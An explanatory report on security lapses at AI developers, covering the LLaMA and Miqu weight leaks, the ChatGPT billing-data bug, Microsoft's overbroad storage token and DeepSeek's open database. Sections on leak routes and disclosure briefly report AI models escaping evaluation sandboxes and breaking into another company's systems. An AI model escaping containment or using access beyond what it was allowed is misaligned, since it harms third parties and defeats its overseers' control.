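# Security lapses at AI developers: data exposure, unauthorised access and weak internal controls

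## What AI developers have to protect and how it gets out

AI developers are companies that train AI models or serve them to customers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Since 2023, AI developers and their suppliers have repeatedly lost control of things they meant to keep private, including source code, customer records, passwords and access to unreleased models. Criminals caused some of these losses, and employees caused others by leaving a database open to the internet or posting a key on a public website.

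Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual survey of security cases across all industries, defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It defines a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed, not just suspected, to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. A database left open to strangers for a week is therefore an incident, but it counts as a breach only once someone establishes that a stranger read the data, and a company with poor records may never find out whether one did.

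### What a developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its maker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, called them an AI developer's "crown jewels", largely because they cost far more to produce than to use once stolen. Producing them takes huge quantities of data, specialist methods and computing time. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing that then cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words. These figures are now dated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by experts from more than 30 countries, put the development cost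 of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes their weights more valuable to steal.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been copied. A hosting website can take a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved it can post it again. A thief can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot force later fixes onto the stolen copy. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published weights deliberately, so theft is not a concern for those models. Whether weights have ever been stolen depends on what counts as theft. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model had leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. Both statements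 can be true because the leaks RAND cited began with people to whom the developers had given the files.

Training methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from RAND, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, such as a way of cleaning data or a recipe for further training once the basic model exists. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals weights has one finished model they can use at once, while someone who steals a method can apply it to every model they train afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers. A thief who lacks these can still sell the method.

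Once a rival learns a secret method, the developer cannot take it back, although the loss shrinks as others discover the method independently, sometimes within weeks. Many of the most valuable methods are also simple enough to pass on in conversation. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how developers can keep attackers from planting hidden behaviour in models, described the protection of these secrets as significantly underdeveloped. Many of the methods are written down in source code, where programmers sometimes also leave passwords.

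Much of a developer's training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, as RAND pointed out, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The material that a developer pays specialists to write is more sensitive, because it shows a competitor what the company is trying to teach its models and how. A leak of this material can't be undone, though the material becomes less useful as newer models need different training.

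A stranger who reads an AI developer's chat records may see other companies' secrets as well as people's private affairs. Verizon reported that source code was the most common type of file that employees sent to AI services against their employers' rules, and that 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. After a leak, the developer can fix the flaw and warn its customers, but it cannot make the exposed conversations private again.

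A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer system who is making a request and what they may do. One common kind, the API key, lets a program use a model or service over the internet. A thief with a credential can do whatever its owner could, from running up a bill to reading a company's whole codebase. A stolen credential is the one loss that a developer can largely repair, by cancelling it and issuing another. Cancelling it does not recover anything the thief has already copied, so the harm depends a good deal on how quickly somebody notices the theft.

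Restricted models are models that a developer has not released, or has opened only to chosen organisations. An outsider who gains access can use abilities that the developer judged unready or unsafe for the public, without copying any files. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats models used inside the company as high-value targets for theft, and also as tools that increase the damage a malicious insider can do. The developer can shut an intruder out, but the intruder keeps the model's answers, which can be used for distillation, a technique in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). The allegation suggests how much a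 government thinks outsiders can obtain through access alone.

### The routes out

Verizon examined more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Among those not caused by plain errors or misuse by staff, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases and through stolen or guessed credentials in 13%. Of all the breaches, 48% involved a third party such as a supplier, and 62% involved a human element, such as a mistake or an employee falling for a trick. These categories overlap, and the figures cover every industry, so they are only a rough guide to AI developers.

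A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open even though its software works as designed. A database may be open to anyone who finds its address, or a storage folder may be set to "public" when it should be private, so outsiders can get in without breaking in. Such settings can persist for a long time. When Verizon tracked weak passwords and wrong permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts, the companies took almost eight months to fix half of them.

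A similar lapse is publishing credentials by accident. A programmer writes a key into code to get it working, forgets about it, and later uploads the code to a public site. Anyone who finds the key can then log in as its owner, and the login looks legitimate to the system.

In an intrusion, an outsider exploits a software flaw or persuades an employee to hand over a password, then moves from one system to the next. The flaw often has a known fix. Organisations in Verizon's data fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and the median repair took 43 days.

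An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access who takes, leaks or misuses what they can reach. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted in a US court of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs under stolen identities. Most insider leaks are probably less dramatic. Experts at the workshop behind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study ranked human sources as the most serious threat to training methods, and worried as much about researchers who talk too freely at conferences as about spies.

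Suppliers are outside companies that hold a developer's data or have access to its systems or models. Using them increases the number of people who can make a mistake. Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to businesses, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers in the second breach came in through an outside firm that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Notion, a Fireworks customer, then had to warn its own customers. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder deliberately exploits this kind of trust by tampering with software or a service that the victims have already allowed into their systems.

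Information can also get out through research systems, a route more specific to AI. Developers test new models in evaluation environments, which are computers meant to be isolated, and the models can write and run programs there. If the isolation is poor, a model may find the gap before an intruder does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models found such a gap and broke into another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. A less noticeable version of the problem arises with the coding assistants that developers give their staff, because an assistant with access to the entire codebase can show employees material they have no permission to open.

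These routes often demand very little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to obtain training methods and asked specialists which ones were feasible for five grades of attacker, the lowest being one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The specialists judged that even this person could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigurations and former employees, trick staff, and tamper with shared software. These judgements come from about 20 people and concern training methods rather than model weights. Still, the researchers' explanation that these attacks succeed mainly because the defender has been careless fits the Verizon figures.

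### The basic defences

Authentication verifies who is requesting access. A password alone is weak because people reuse passwords and give them away, so careful organisations add a second check, such as a code from a phone. The measure is old and cheap, but companies still neglect it. Only 23% of the suppliers in Verizon's data had fully fixed missing or faulty second checks on their cloud accounts.

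Authentication doesn't prevent a legitimate user from having too much access. The rule of least privilege addresses this by giving each person or program only the access its task needs. It also limits the damage from a stolen key, which might then open one folder instead of everything. Network separation applies the same principle to machines. If the computers that hold model weights have no connection to the ones that run the company's website, an intruder on the website can't reach the weights from there.

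Logging means recording who opened what and when, and alerts draw attention to unusual entries, such as a very large transfer at night. A company needs logs to establish later what an intruder took, though they don't stop the intrusion. How useful an alert is depends on the person who reads it.

Limiting and monitoring access works better for weights than for anything else a developer owns. The files for a frontier model run to terabytes, so an outgoing copy is easy to notice, and most staff who work with a model never need to read the whole file. RAND therefore urged developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and add layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything. In 2024 it judged that most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year and that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted them. Methods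 can be passed on in a conversation, so the nearest equivalent for them is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

### Why AI developers are awkward to defend

Few companies besides frontier AI developers have put hundreds of millions of dollars into files that would fit on a handful of portable drives. A state that steals the drawings for a rival's jet engine must still learn to build it, but stolen model weights work as they are. Frontier developers therefore attract the kind of attackers that private companies seldom face alone. Gekker and colleagues argue that the market will not pay for defences against them, because each further layer costs the company more while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

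Secrecy is also hard to maintain because AI development depends on sharing information. Researchers make progress by reading one another's code and trying variations on it, and engineers who make a model run faster need to know how it is built. Each additional person with access is another possible source of a leak. According to *AI Integrity*, many security measures carry "significant productivity taxes", which keep companies from adopting them. The few companies racing to release new models every few months have a strong reason to put these measures off. A developer also cannot disconnect its best model from the internet, because customers use it there all day.

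Rapid growth makes matters worse. Fireworks was founded in 2022 and had more than 10,000 customers at the time of the attack. A company growing that fast hires people faster than it can vet them, and the permissions it granted when it was small tend to remain in place. It also relies on outsiders: contractors who write and label training data, firms that host its machines, and testers who need early access to a model because it might be dangerous. Each holds sensitive material or a means of access to it, and the developer's own defences do not extend to their workplaces.

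### How cases become known

Many cases become public through the company's own notice. The company knows the most about what happened, but it also chooses how to describe it. Fireworks, for example, referred to a "limited number of customer accounts", which could mean a dozen or several hundred. Reporters sometimes learn more from current and former employees, but readers usually cannot identify these sources. Court files are detailed, and people who lie in them under oath risk prosecution. But the files appear late, and the claims in a complaint are one side's allegations until a court rules.

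Security firms find many of the open databases and stray keys, and they often publish evidence that others can check. They also sell the remedy, which gives them a reason to describe each discovery as serious. Some of the policy literature has a similar conflict of interest. Three of the twelve people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of frontier developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. Occasionally the victim is the first to disclose an attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected one, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

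Many lapses never become public in any of these ways. A company may fix a flaw quietly, or the attacker may escape detection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, raises both possibilities about its own data. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on press coverage. Reporting to them is voluntary and brings no reward, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives as a likely cause of underreporting.

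Financial filings provide little of the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the documents that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings more often mentioned risks in general terms, naming the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack. The study covers all kinds of AI harm, so it does not measure how often companies leave security incidents undisclosed. Privately held developers generally do not make such filings.

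Gekker and colleagues argue that public disclosures represent "only a fraction of actual attack activity", especially for targets like frontier AI systems. They don't estimate the fraction, and probably nobody could. They add that developers lack a proper channel for telling one another about attacks, so a company often doesn't learn what another has discovered until it is attacked in the same way.

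The gaps in the public record are unlikely to be random. Outsiders can find an open database or a published key and report it without the company's consent. If a patient intruder copies research documents and leaves, only the company is in a position to notice, and it may not. Counts of known cases may therefore overstate how common carelessness is relative to espionage. They also make companies that keep poor logs or disclose little look more secure than they are, while a developer with several published lapses may just have looked harder for them.

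## Model weights leaked by early recipients: Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's "Miqu"

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights involved a break-in. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA models on a public message board, apparently after Meta had approved that person to download them. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked "Miqu", a model that Mistral had supplied to that customer.

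### How LLaMA got out

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). Meta prohibited commercial use and would decide case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry got access (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). It sent approved applicants the model files so that they could study and retrain the models, whereas OpenAI and Google let outsiders use their newest models only over the internet.

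The restricted release of LLaMA was a compromise. Three months earlier, Meta had openly released Galactica, a model for scientific text, but shut down the demo after three days because its invented references appalled scientists. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, giving that episode as the reason for the restrictions on LLaMA. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's legal and policy teams had also resisted an open release because they expected the company to be blamed for any misuse. Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests for access.

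On Friday, March 3, a week after the announcement, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. A torrent is a small file that lets a program download a larger one in pieces from other people's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. The link spread quickly. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone asked Meta to add the link to its LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

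Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), published his own account of what happened next. While downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, so Presser used it to download LLaMA from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. He had the models within about half an hour and announced this online. Meta disabled the link within two hours. About 90 minutes after deciding to replace it, Presser had put a copy on a storage service that charged nothing for downloads and pointed his download script there.

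Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. He thought Meta could identify the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of the links it had sent out, but he was guessing about how the company kept its records. In its public statement, Meta did not name anyone or deny the leak. It told Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company said it still believed in its release strategy.

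Meta also tried to get the copies removed. On March 20, more than two weeks after the torrent began circulating, a firm acting for Meta demanded that GitHub take down Presser's project on copyright grounds. GitHub applied the demand to a network of 403 repositories, the original and its copies, according to a note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). Hugging Face, where people share AI models, received a similar request about a page on its site. In a notice there, *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero asked Meta and the page's owner to argue the matter in public if they could.

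In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about LLaMA's "unrestrained availability". Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), put the word "leak" in quotation marks. The senators argued that Meta should have known the model would spread because it had so little protection, and that the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They also objected that LLaMA would write a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked Meta to tell them by June 15 how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what technical safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered keeping the weights on its own machines and giving researchers access there.

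Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, a technology news site, but told staff that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. There seems to be no published written reply to the senators. The following year, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to restrict LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

### How "Miqu" got out

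In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. It attracted attention because of its performance in early tests by enthusiasts. In most of them it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and in one it beat every model except OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company tended to release models without explanation. Others blamed an employee or a customer, VentureBeat reported.

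Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on January 31. In a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the model was an old one, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. He added that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". This may have been an attempt to play down the loss, but it also suggests that the company had not guarded the files closely. Mensch's account is the only evidence about who leaked the model, although he had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about a customer.

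Mistral probably lost less than the test results suggest. It had trained newer models by then, and anyone could already download Llama 2, the model Miqu was based on. The leak let outsiders use the product of Mistral's further training for free.

### Why permission did not hold

An approval form lets a developer check who people are before sending them model weights, and a licence or contract gives it grounds to complain if they break the terms. Neither stops a leaked copy from working for anyone who obtains it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-108*) that a developer that runs a model itself can cut off a user who breaks the rules, but that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands".

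The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of the 4,000 researchers who received LLaMA had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. If vetting had made each person ten times less likely to leak them, the chance would still have been about 33%. Mistral dealt with only a few customers, but these were companies, and an employee who leaks a model may never have read the contract that forbids it.

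Model weights can be copied quickly. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so its weights take up about 130 gigabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would transfer them in about 17 minutes. Presser's account is consistent with this estimate. At the speed he reported, all four LLaMA models, which total about 236 gigabytes, would take 18 minutes.

A 2-terabyte model, closer in size to today's frontier models, would take about four and a half hours to transfer over the same 1-gigabit line, and limits on outgoing data can make the transfer take much longer. Such limits could not have prevented the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, because both developers had deliberately sent the files to outside recipients.

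The leaked copy of Miqu was "quantised", meaning that somebody had compressed it by storing each weight less precisely. Storing LLaMA's largest model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks it from 130 gigabytes to about 33 and cuts the transfer time from 17 minutes to just over four. The compressed model usually gives slightly worse answers but runs on cheaper machines. On March 11, 2023, eight days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reported that he was running the smallest LLaMA model on his laptop from a 4-gigabyte file. Compression therefore makes a leak harder to spot by its size and useful to more people.

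Mensch also described the leaked copy as watermarked. A watermark is a hidden pattern by which the owner can recognise a file. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the owner can trace a leak to a customer, but a pattern shared by all copies shows only whose model it is. Mensch did not say which kind Mistral had used, or whether it had led him to the employee. A watermark does not stop people from running or copying the model. It mainly serves to deter leaks, and only by recipients who know about it and fear the consequences. Compression alters every weight slightly and may degrade a watermark, although Mensch's remark suggests that this one survived.

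### Did the spread of LLaMA do good or harm?

Supporters of open models came to see the LLaMA leak as fortunate. VentureBeat wrote at the end of 2023 that it gave developers around the world their first full access to a model roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT series, and that they produced many new versions. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, valued LLaMA mainly as proof that such models could run on ordinary people's computers. According to an article carried by the NZ Herald, a Google engineer warned colleagues in a memo, which also leaked, that Google and OpenAI could lose their lead to open models like LLaMA.

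The leak may also have changed Meta's policy. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders, and that people wrote in urging them to release the next one openly. Law firms and health companies, for example, could adapt an open model without handing their data to a supplier. After weekly debates among executives, Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, free for research and most commercial uses. But LeCun had wanted open releases since he joined the company in 2013, so the leak probably strengthened his existing case.

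Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still could not easily use it while any determined criminal could. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a longer-term danger. He argued that nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so each widely distributed one gives somebody another chance to discover a dangerous ability that its maker can no longer remove. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, and several defenders of LLaMA suspected that commercial rivalry motivated the alarm.

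The early evidence of harm was weak. The senators pointed to people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and to Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from it. A member of the Stanford team got Alpaca to explain how to dispose of a dead body and to produce racist text, the NZ Herald reported, and the university took the demonstration offline. Alpaca showed how easily people could misuse LLaMA, but it did not depend on the leak, because Meta had approved Stanford's access. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. By then Meta had published several versions for anyone to download, so the leak may have played no part.

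Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was too small and weak to pose an unacceptable risk. He also said its release had made little difference to the spread of language models, because a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model with 40 billion parameters. If he was right, the leak did less harm than the senators feared and less for research than its admirers claimed. Even Amodei, who thought open releases were on "a very dangerous path", told the U.S. Senate hearing that the models released so far posed relatively limited risks. He objected to releasing much stronger models in the same way.

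### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

Neither case involved the theft of a leading closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no report of such a theft up to December 2025. A news search extending to December 2026 found none either, but a single search is not enough to establish that no theft came to light in 2026. The search returned stories about models that got out of their test environments, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe. A model can break into another company's computers in this way while its weights stay on the developer's own machines.

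If a state or a rival company stole a frontier model, the public would probably not hear of it as it did with LLaMA and Miqu, because the thief would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Those leaks became known within days because the leakers wanted other people to have the files.

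## Data left readable by strangers: ChatGPT, Microsoft and DeepSeek

Meta and Mistral lost control of their models because recipients passed on the files. In three other well-documented cases, strangers could read private data without breaking in. For nine hours in March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's billing details. In September 2023, Microsoft disclosed that its AI researchers had published a link to 38 terabytes of private files. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, left a database of chat records on the internet without a password.

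### How ChatGPT mixed up its users

On Monday, March 20, 2023, several ChatGPT users reported seeing other people's conversation histories in their accounts (Paganini, 2023, *OpenAI*). OpenAI took the service offline the same day and published a technical explanation that Friday.

OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, free software that its servers used to communicate with a cache, which is a fast temporary store. OpenAI kept users' details there so that its servers did not have to look them up in the main database for every request. To save time, redis-py reused a pool of open connections to the cache. On each connection, requests went into one queue and replies came out of another, and the software treated the next reply as the answer to the current request.

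Suppose Anna opens her account page. The server takes a connection from the pool and requests her details, but cancels the request before reading the reply. The connection goes back to the pool with Anna's details still waiting in it. Ben then opens his page, and the server picks the same connection and reads Anna's details first. Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data for the new request, so the user got an error message. Sometimes the type matched, and the server passed on the stranger's data as if it were valid.

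At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Until 10 a.m., when subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, opened the page for managing their subscription, they might see another subscriber's name, email address and payment address, along with the type, last four digits and expiry date of that person's credit card. Some subscription confirmation emails, which included the card type and last four digits, went to the wrong people. Full card numbers never appeared. Users could also see the titles of strangers' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation.

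According to OpenAI, the bug may have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. That figure is roughly an upper limit, because a stranger could see the details only by opening the right page or email at the right moment. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose details were actually seen was "extremely low". It gave no figure for the chat titles. It also said that a few misdirected emails might have gone out before March 20, although it had not confirmed any.

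An ordinary ownership check would have stopped the leak. Before showing cached data, the server checks that it belongs to the person requesting it, and refuses if it doesn't. OpenAI added such checks afterwards. They work whatever the fault in the underlying software, which is useful because few companies can inspect every line of the open-source code they rely on. OpenAI also sent a fix to redis-py's maintainers, searched its logs to work out whom to warn, and improved its logging so that it could recognise the problem if it happened again. The logging change suggests that the earlier logs were not good enough to reveal the leak, which would explain why users noticed first.

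### Italy's fine and its annulment

OpenAI reported the leak to Ireland's data protection regulator on March 23 and emailed the users who might be affected the next day, including 440 in Italy. It did not notify the Italian regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which learned of the leak from the press. On March 30 the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. On April 11 it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision fining the company. The conditions dealt with privacy notices, children's access and the use of personal data to train models, and none concerned the bug.

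The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator unless the breach poses no risk to people. Under the law's "one-stop shop" arrangement, a company with its main European office in one member state deals mostly with that country's regulator. OpenAI was preparing to open an Irish subsidiary when it reported the leak to Ireland's regulator, and formally created the subsidiary the next day, March 24. It said it had assumed in good faith that Ireland would share the report with the other regulators. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the leak happened, so it should have notified Italy directly. By the same reasoning, OpenAI presumably owed a separate report to every member state with affected users, which was a lot to ask of a company with fewer than 400 employees in three days.

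In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Only €320,000 of this, about 2%, related to the leak, and it was for failing to notify the Garante, not for the bug. Another €9 million was for training models without first establishing a legal basis, for poor privacy information and for the lack of age checks. The remaining €5.68 million was for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered.

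The Garante rated the failure to notify as a minor violation because the breach affected few Italians and involved no especially sensitive data, and because OpenAI fixed it quickly and reported it to Ireland. Earlier in the case, however, the Garante had treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission that the risk was high, since the law requires companies to warn individuals only when it is. OpenAI answered that it had sent the emails voluntarily. If regulators commonly reasoned as the Garante did, companies would have a reason to tell their customers less.

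OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland when Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on February 15, 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante reached its decision.

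The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and keeping those it considered finished, including the missed report. The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's board of data protection regulators, under which any pending case moves once a company gains a main office in the EU. The court added that if jurisdiction depended on the type of violation, a court would have to examine the substance of a case before knowing whether the regulator could bring it.

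Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, disputes the ruling and doubts that Ireland can act, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had any Irish office. If the scholars are right, no regulator can punish that conduct. The Irish regulator would in any case be an odd choice to pursue the missed report, since it was the only regulator OpenAI told.

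It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed to Italy's highest court. The fine is currently void, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI should have notified Italy. The temporary ban had a more lasting effect. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice and gave people a way to keep their data out of training.

### The link that opened Microsoft's storage account

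Microsoft's AI research division offered free image-recognition models on a GitHub page, which told visitors to download them through a link to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that lets anyone with the link open whatever the token covers without logging in.

The person who creates a token chooses what it opens, what visitors may do there and when it expires. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the exposed token, wrote in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the researchers got all three wrong. Their token opened the entire storage account instead of just the models, and it let visitors read, change and delete files. The researchers posted it on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it by 30 years, to October 6,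 2051. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after it was first posted.

The account held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. In the backups, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Copying everything over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about three and a half days, but an intruder who searched the folders first could have taken the passwords and keys much faster.

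Microsoft (2023) confirmed that its researcher had published the link and that the account held the backups and messages, but made the exposure sound smaller than Wiz had. It described the material as unique to two former employees and said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not explain how this fitted with Wiz's discovery of passwords to Microsoft services. The passwords may have been out of date, or useless without a second login check, but Microsoft did not say so.

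Visitors could also change the files, which may have been more dangerous than being able to read them. The models were in a file format that can run code when opened. An attacker could have carried out a supply-chain attack by replacing them with versions containing malicious code, which researchers following Microsoft's instructions would then have run on their own computers. Wiz described this possibility but reported no sign that it had happened.

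The rule of least privilege would have prevented nearly all of this. Microsoft advises customers to limit such links to the files people need, make them read-only, and set them to expire within an hour. An hour is impractical for a public download page that people may visit for years. Wiz's suggestion of keeping public files in a separate storage account suits this case better, because a badly configured link would then expose only files already meant for publication. Links would still need to be read-only.

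Microsoft regularly scans its own public code for exposed keys. The scan found this link, but the system recorded the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft said it had corrected the cause. It also extended the check it supplies to GitHub to cover any token that grants excessive permissions or stays valid for too long.

An administrator who inspected the storage account would probably not have noticed anything wrong, because its settings still showed it as private. Azure keeps no list of tokens of this kind, since the user's own browser creates them. This made them easy for Microsoft's researchers to set up but hard for anyone else in the company to supervise. To cancel a token, the owner has to replace the account's main key, which disables every other link made with that key.

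### DeepSeek's database without a password

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its low-cost R1 model performed about as well as leading American ones. Researchers at Wiz examined how well the company protected its systems. They found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of which led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. They also looked for open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts different kinds of traffic. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two of DeepSeek's addresses also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000. These ports led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use to store logs, and it had no password.

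Wiz entered a command in an ordinary web browser and got a list of the database's tables. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, 2025. The entries included users' chats and API keys in plain text, along with details of DeepSeek's internal systems. One chat can produce many entries, so the total doesn't show how many users or conversations were exposed. Wiz did not say how many people's chats the table contained, or whether the keys belonged to DeepSeek or its customers.

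Anyone who found the database could also have altered or deleted its contents. Depending on the settings, they might have been able to read passwords and other files on the same server. The researchers did not test this, because they considered it unethical to go beyond listing what was there.

Wiz had trouble finding anyone at DeepSeek to tell, so it eventually wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* quotes Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, giving the time as "less than an hour". Either way, DeepSeek acted much faster than Microsoft, which took two days but had a team to receive such reports.

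It is not known how long the database had been open before that. Wiz published its findings on January 29, so if the exposure began with the oldest entry, it lasted about three weeks. It could have been shorter if DeepSeek recorded the first entries before the database became public, or longer if DeepSeek had deleted older entries.

A password or network separation would have kept Wiz out of DeepSeek's database, which held internal logs and did not need to accept connections from the whole internet. DeepSeek could also have limited the damage by keeping chats and keys out of its logs, or at least by encrypting them. None of these measures is new or expensive. Wiz found the database in minutes, so DeepSeek should have found it too by routinely scanning its own addresses.

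The dispute over OpenAI's fine could also affect DeepSeek. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it has no office in the EU. If the company opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before a regulator issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other one still pending. The commentary does not link these investigations to the open database.

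### What Wiz's evidence can establish

Wiz sells cloud security products, and its report on Microsoft explains how to use them to find similar links. In its report on DeepSeek, Wiz argues that basic mistakes endanger AI companies more than futuristic threats do. Wiz has a commercial interest in that argument, but both cases support it.

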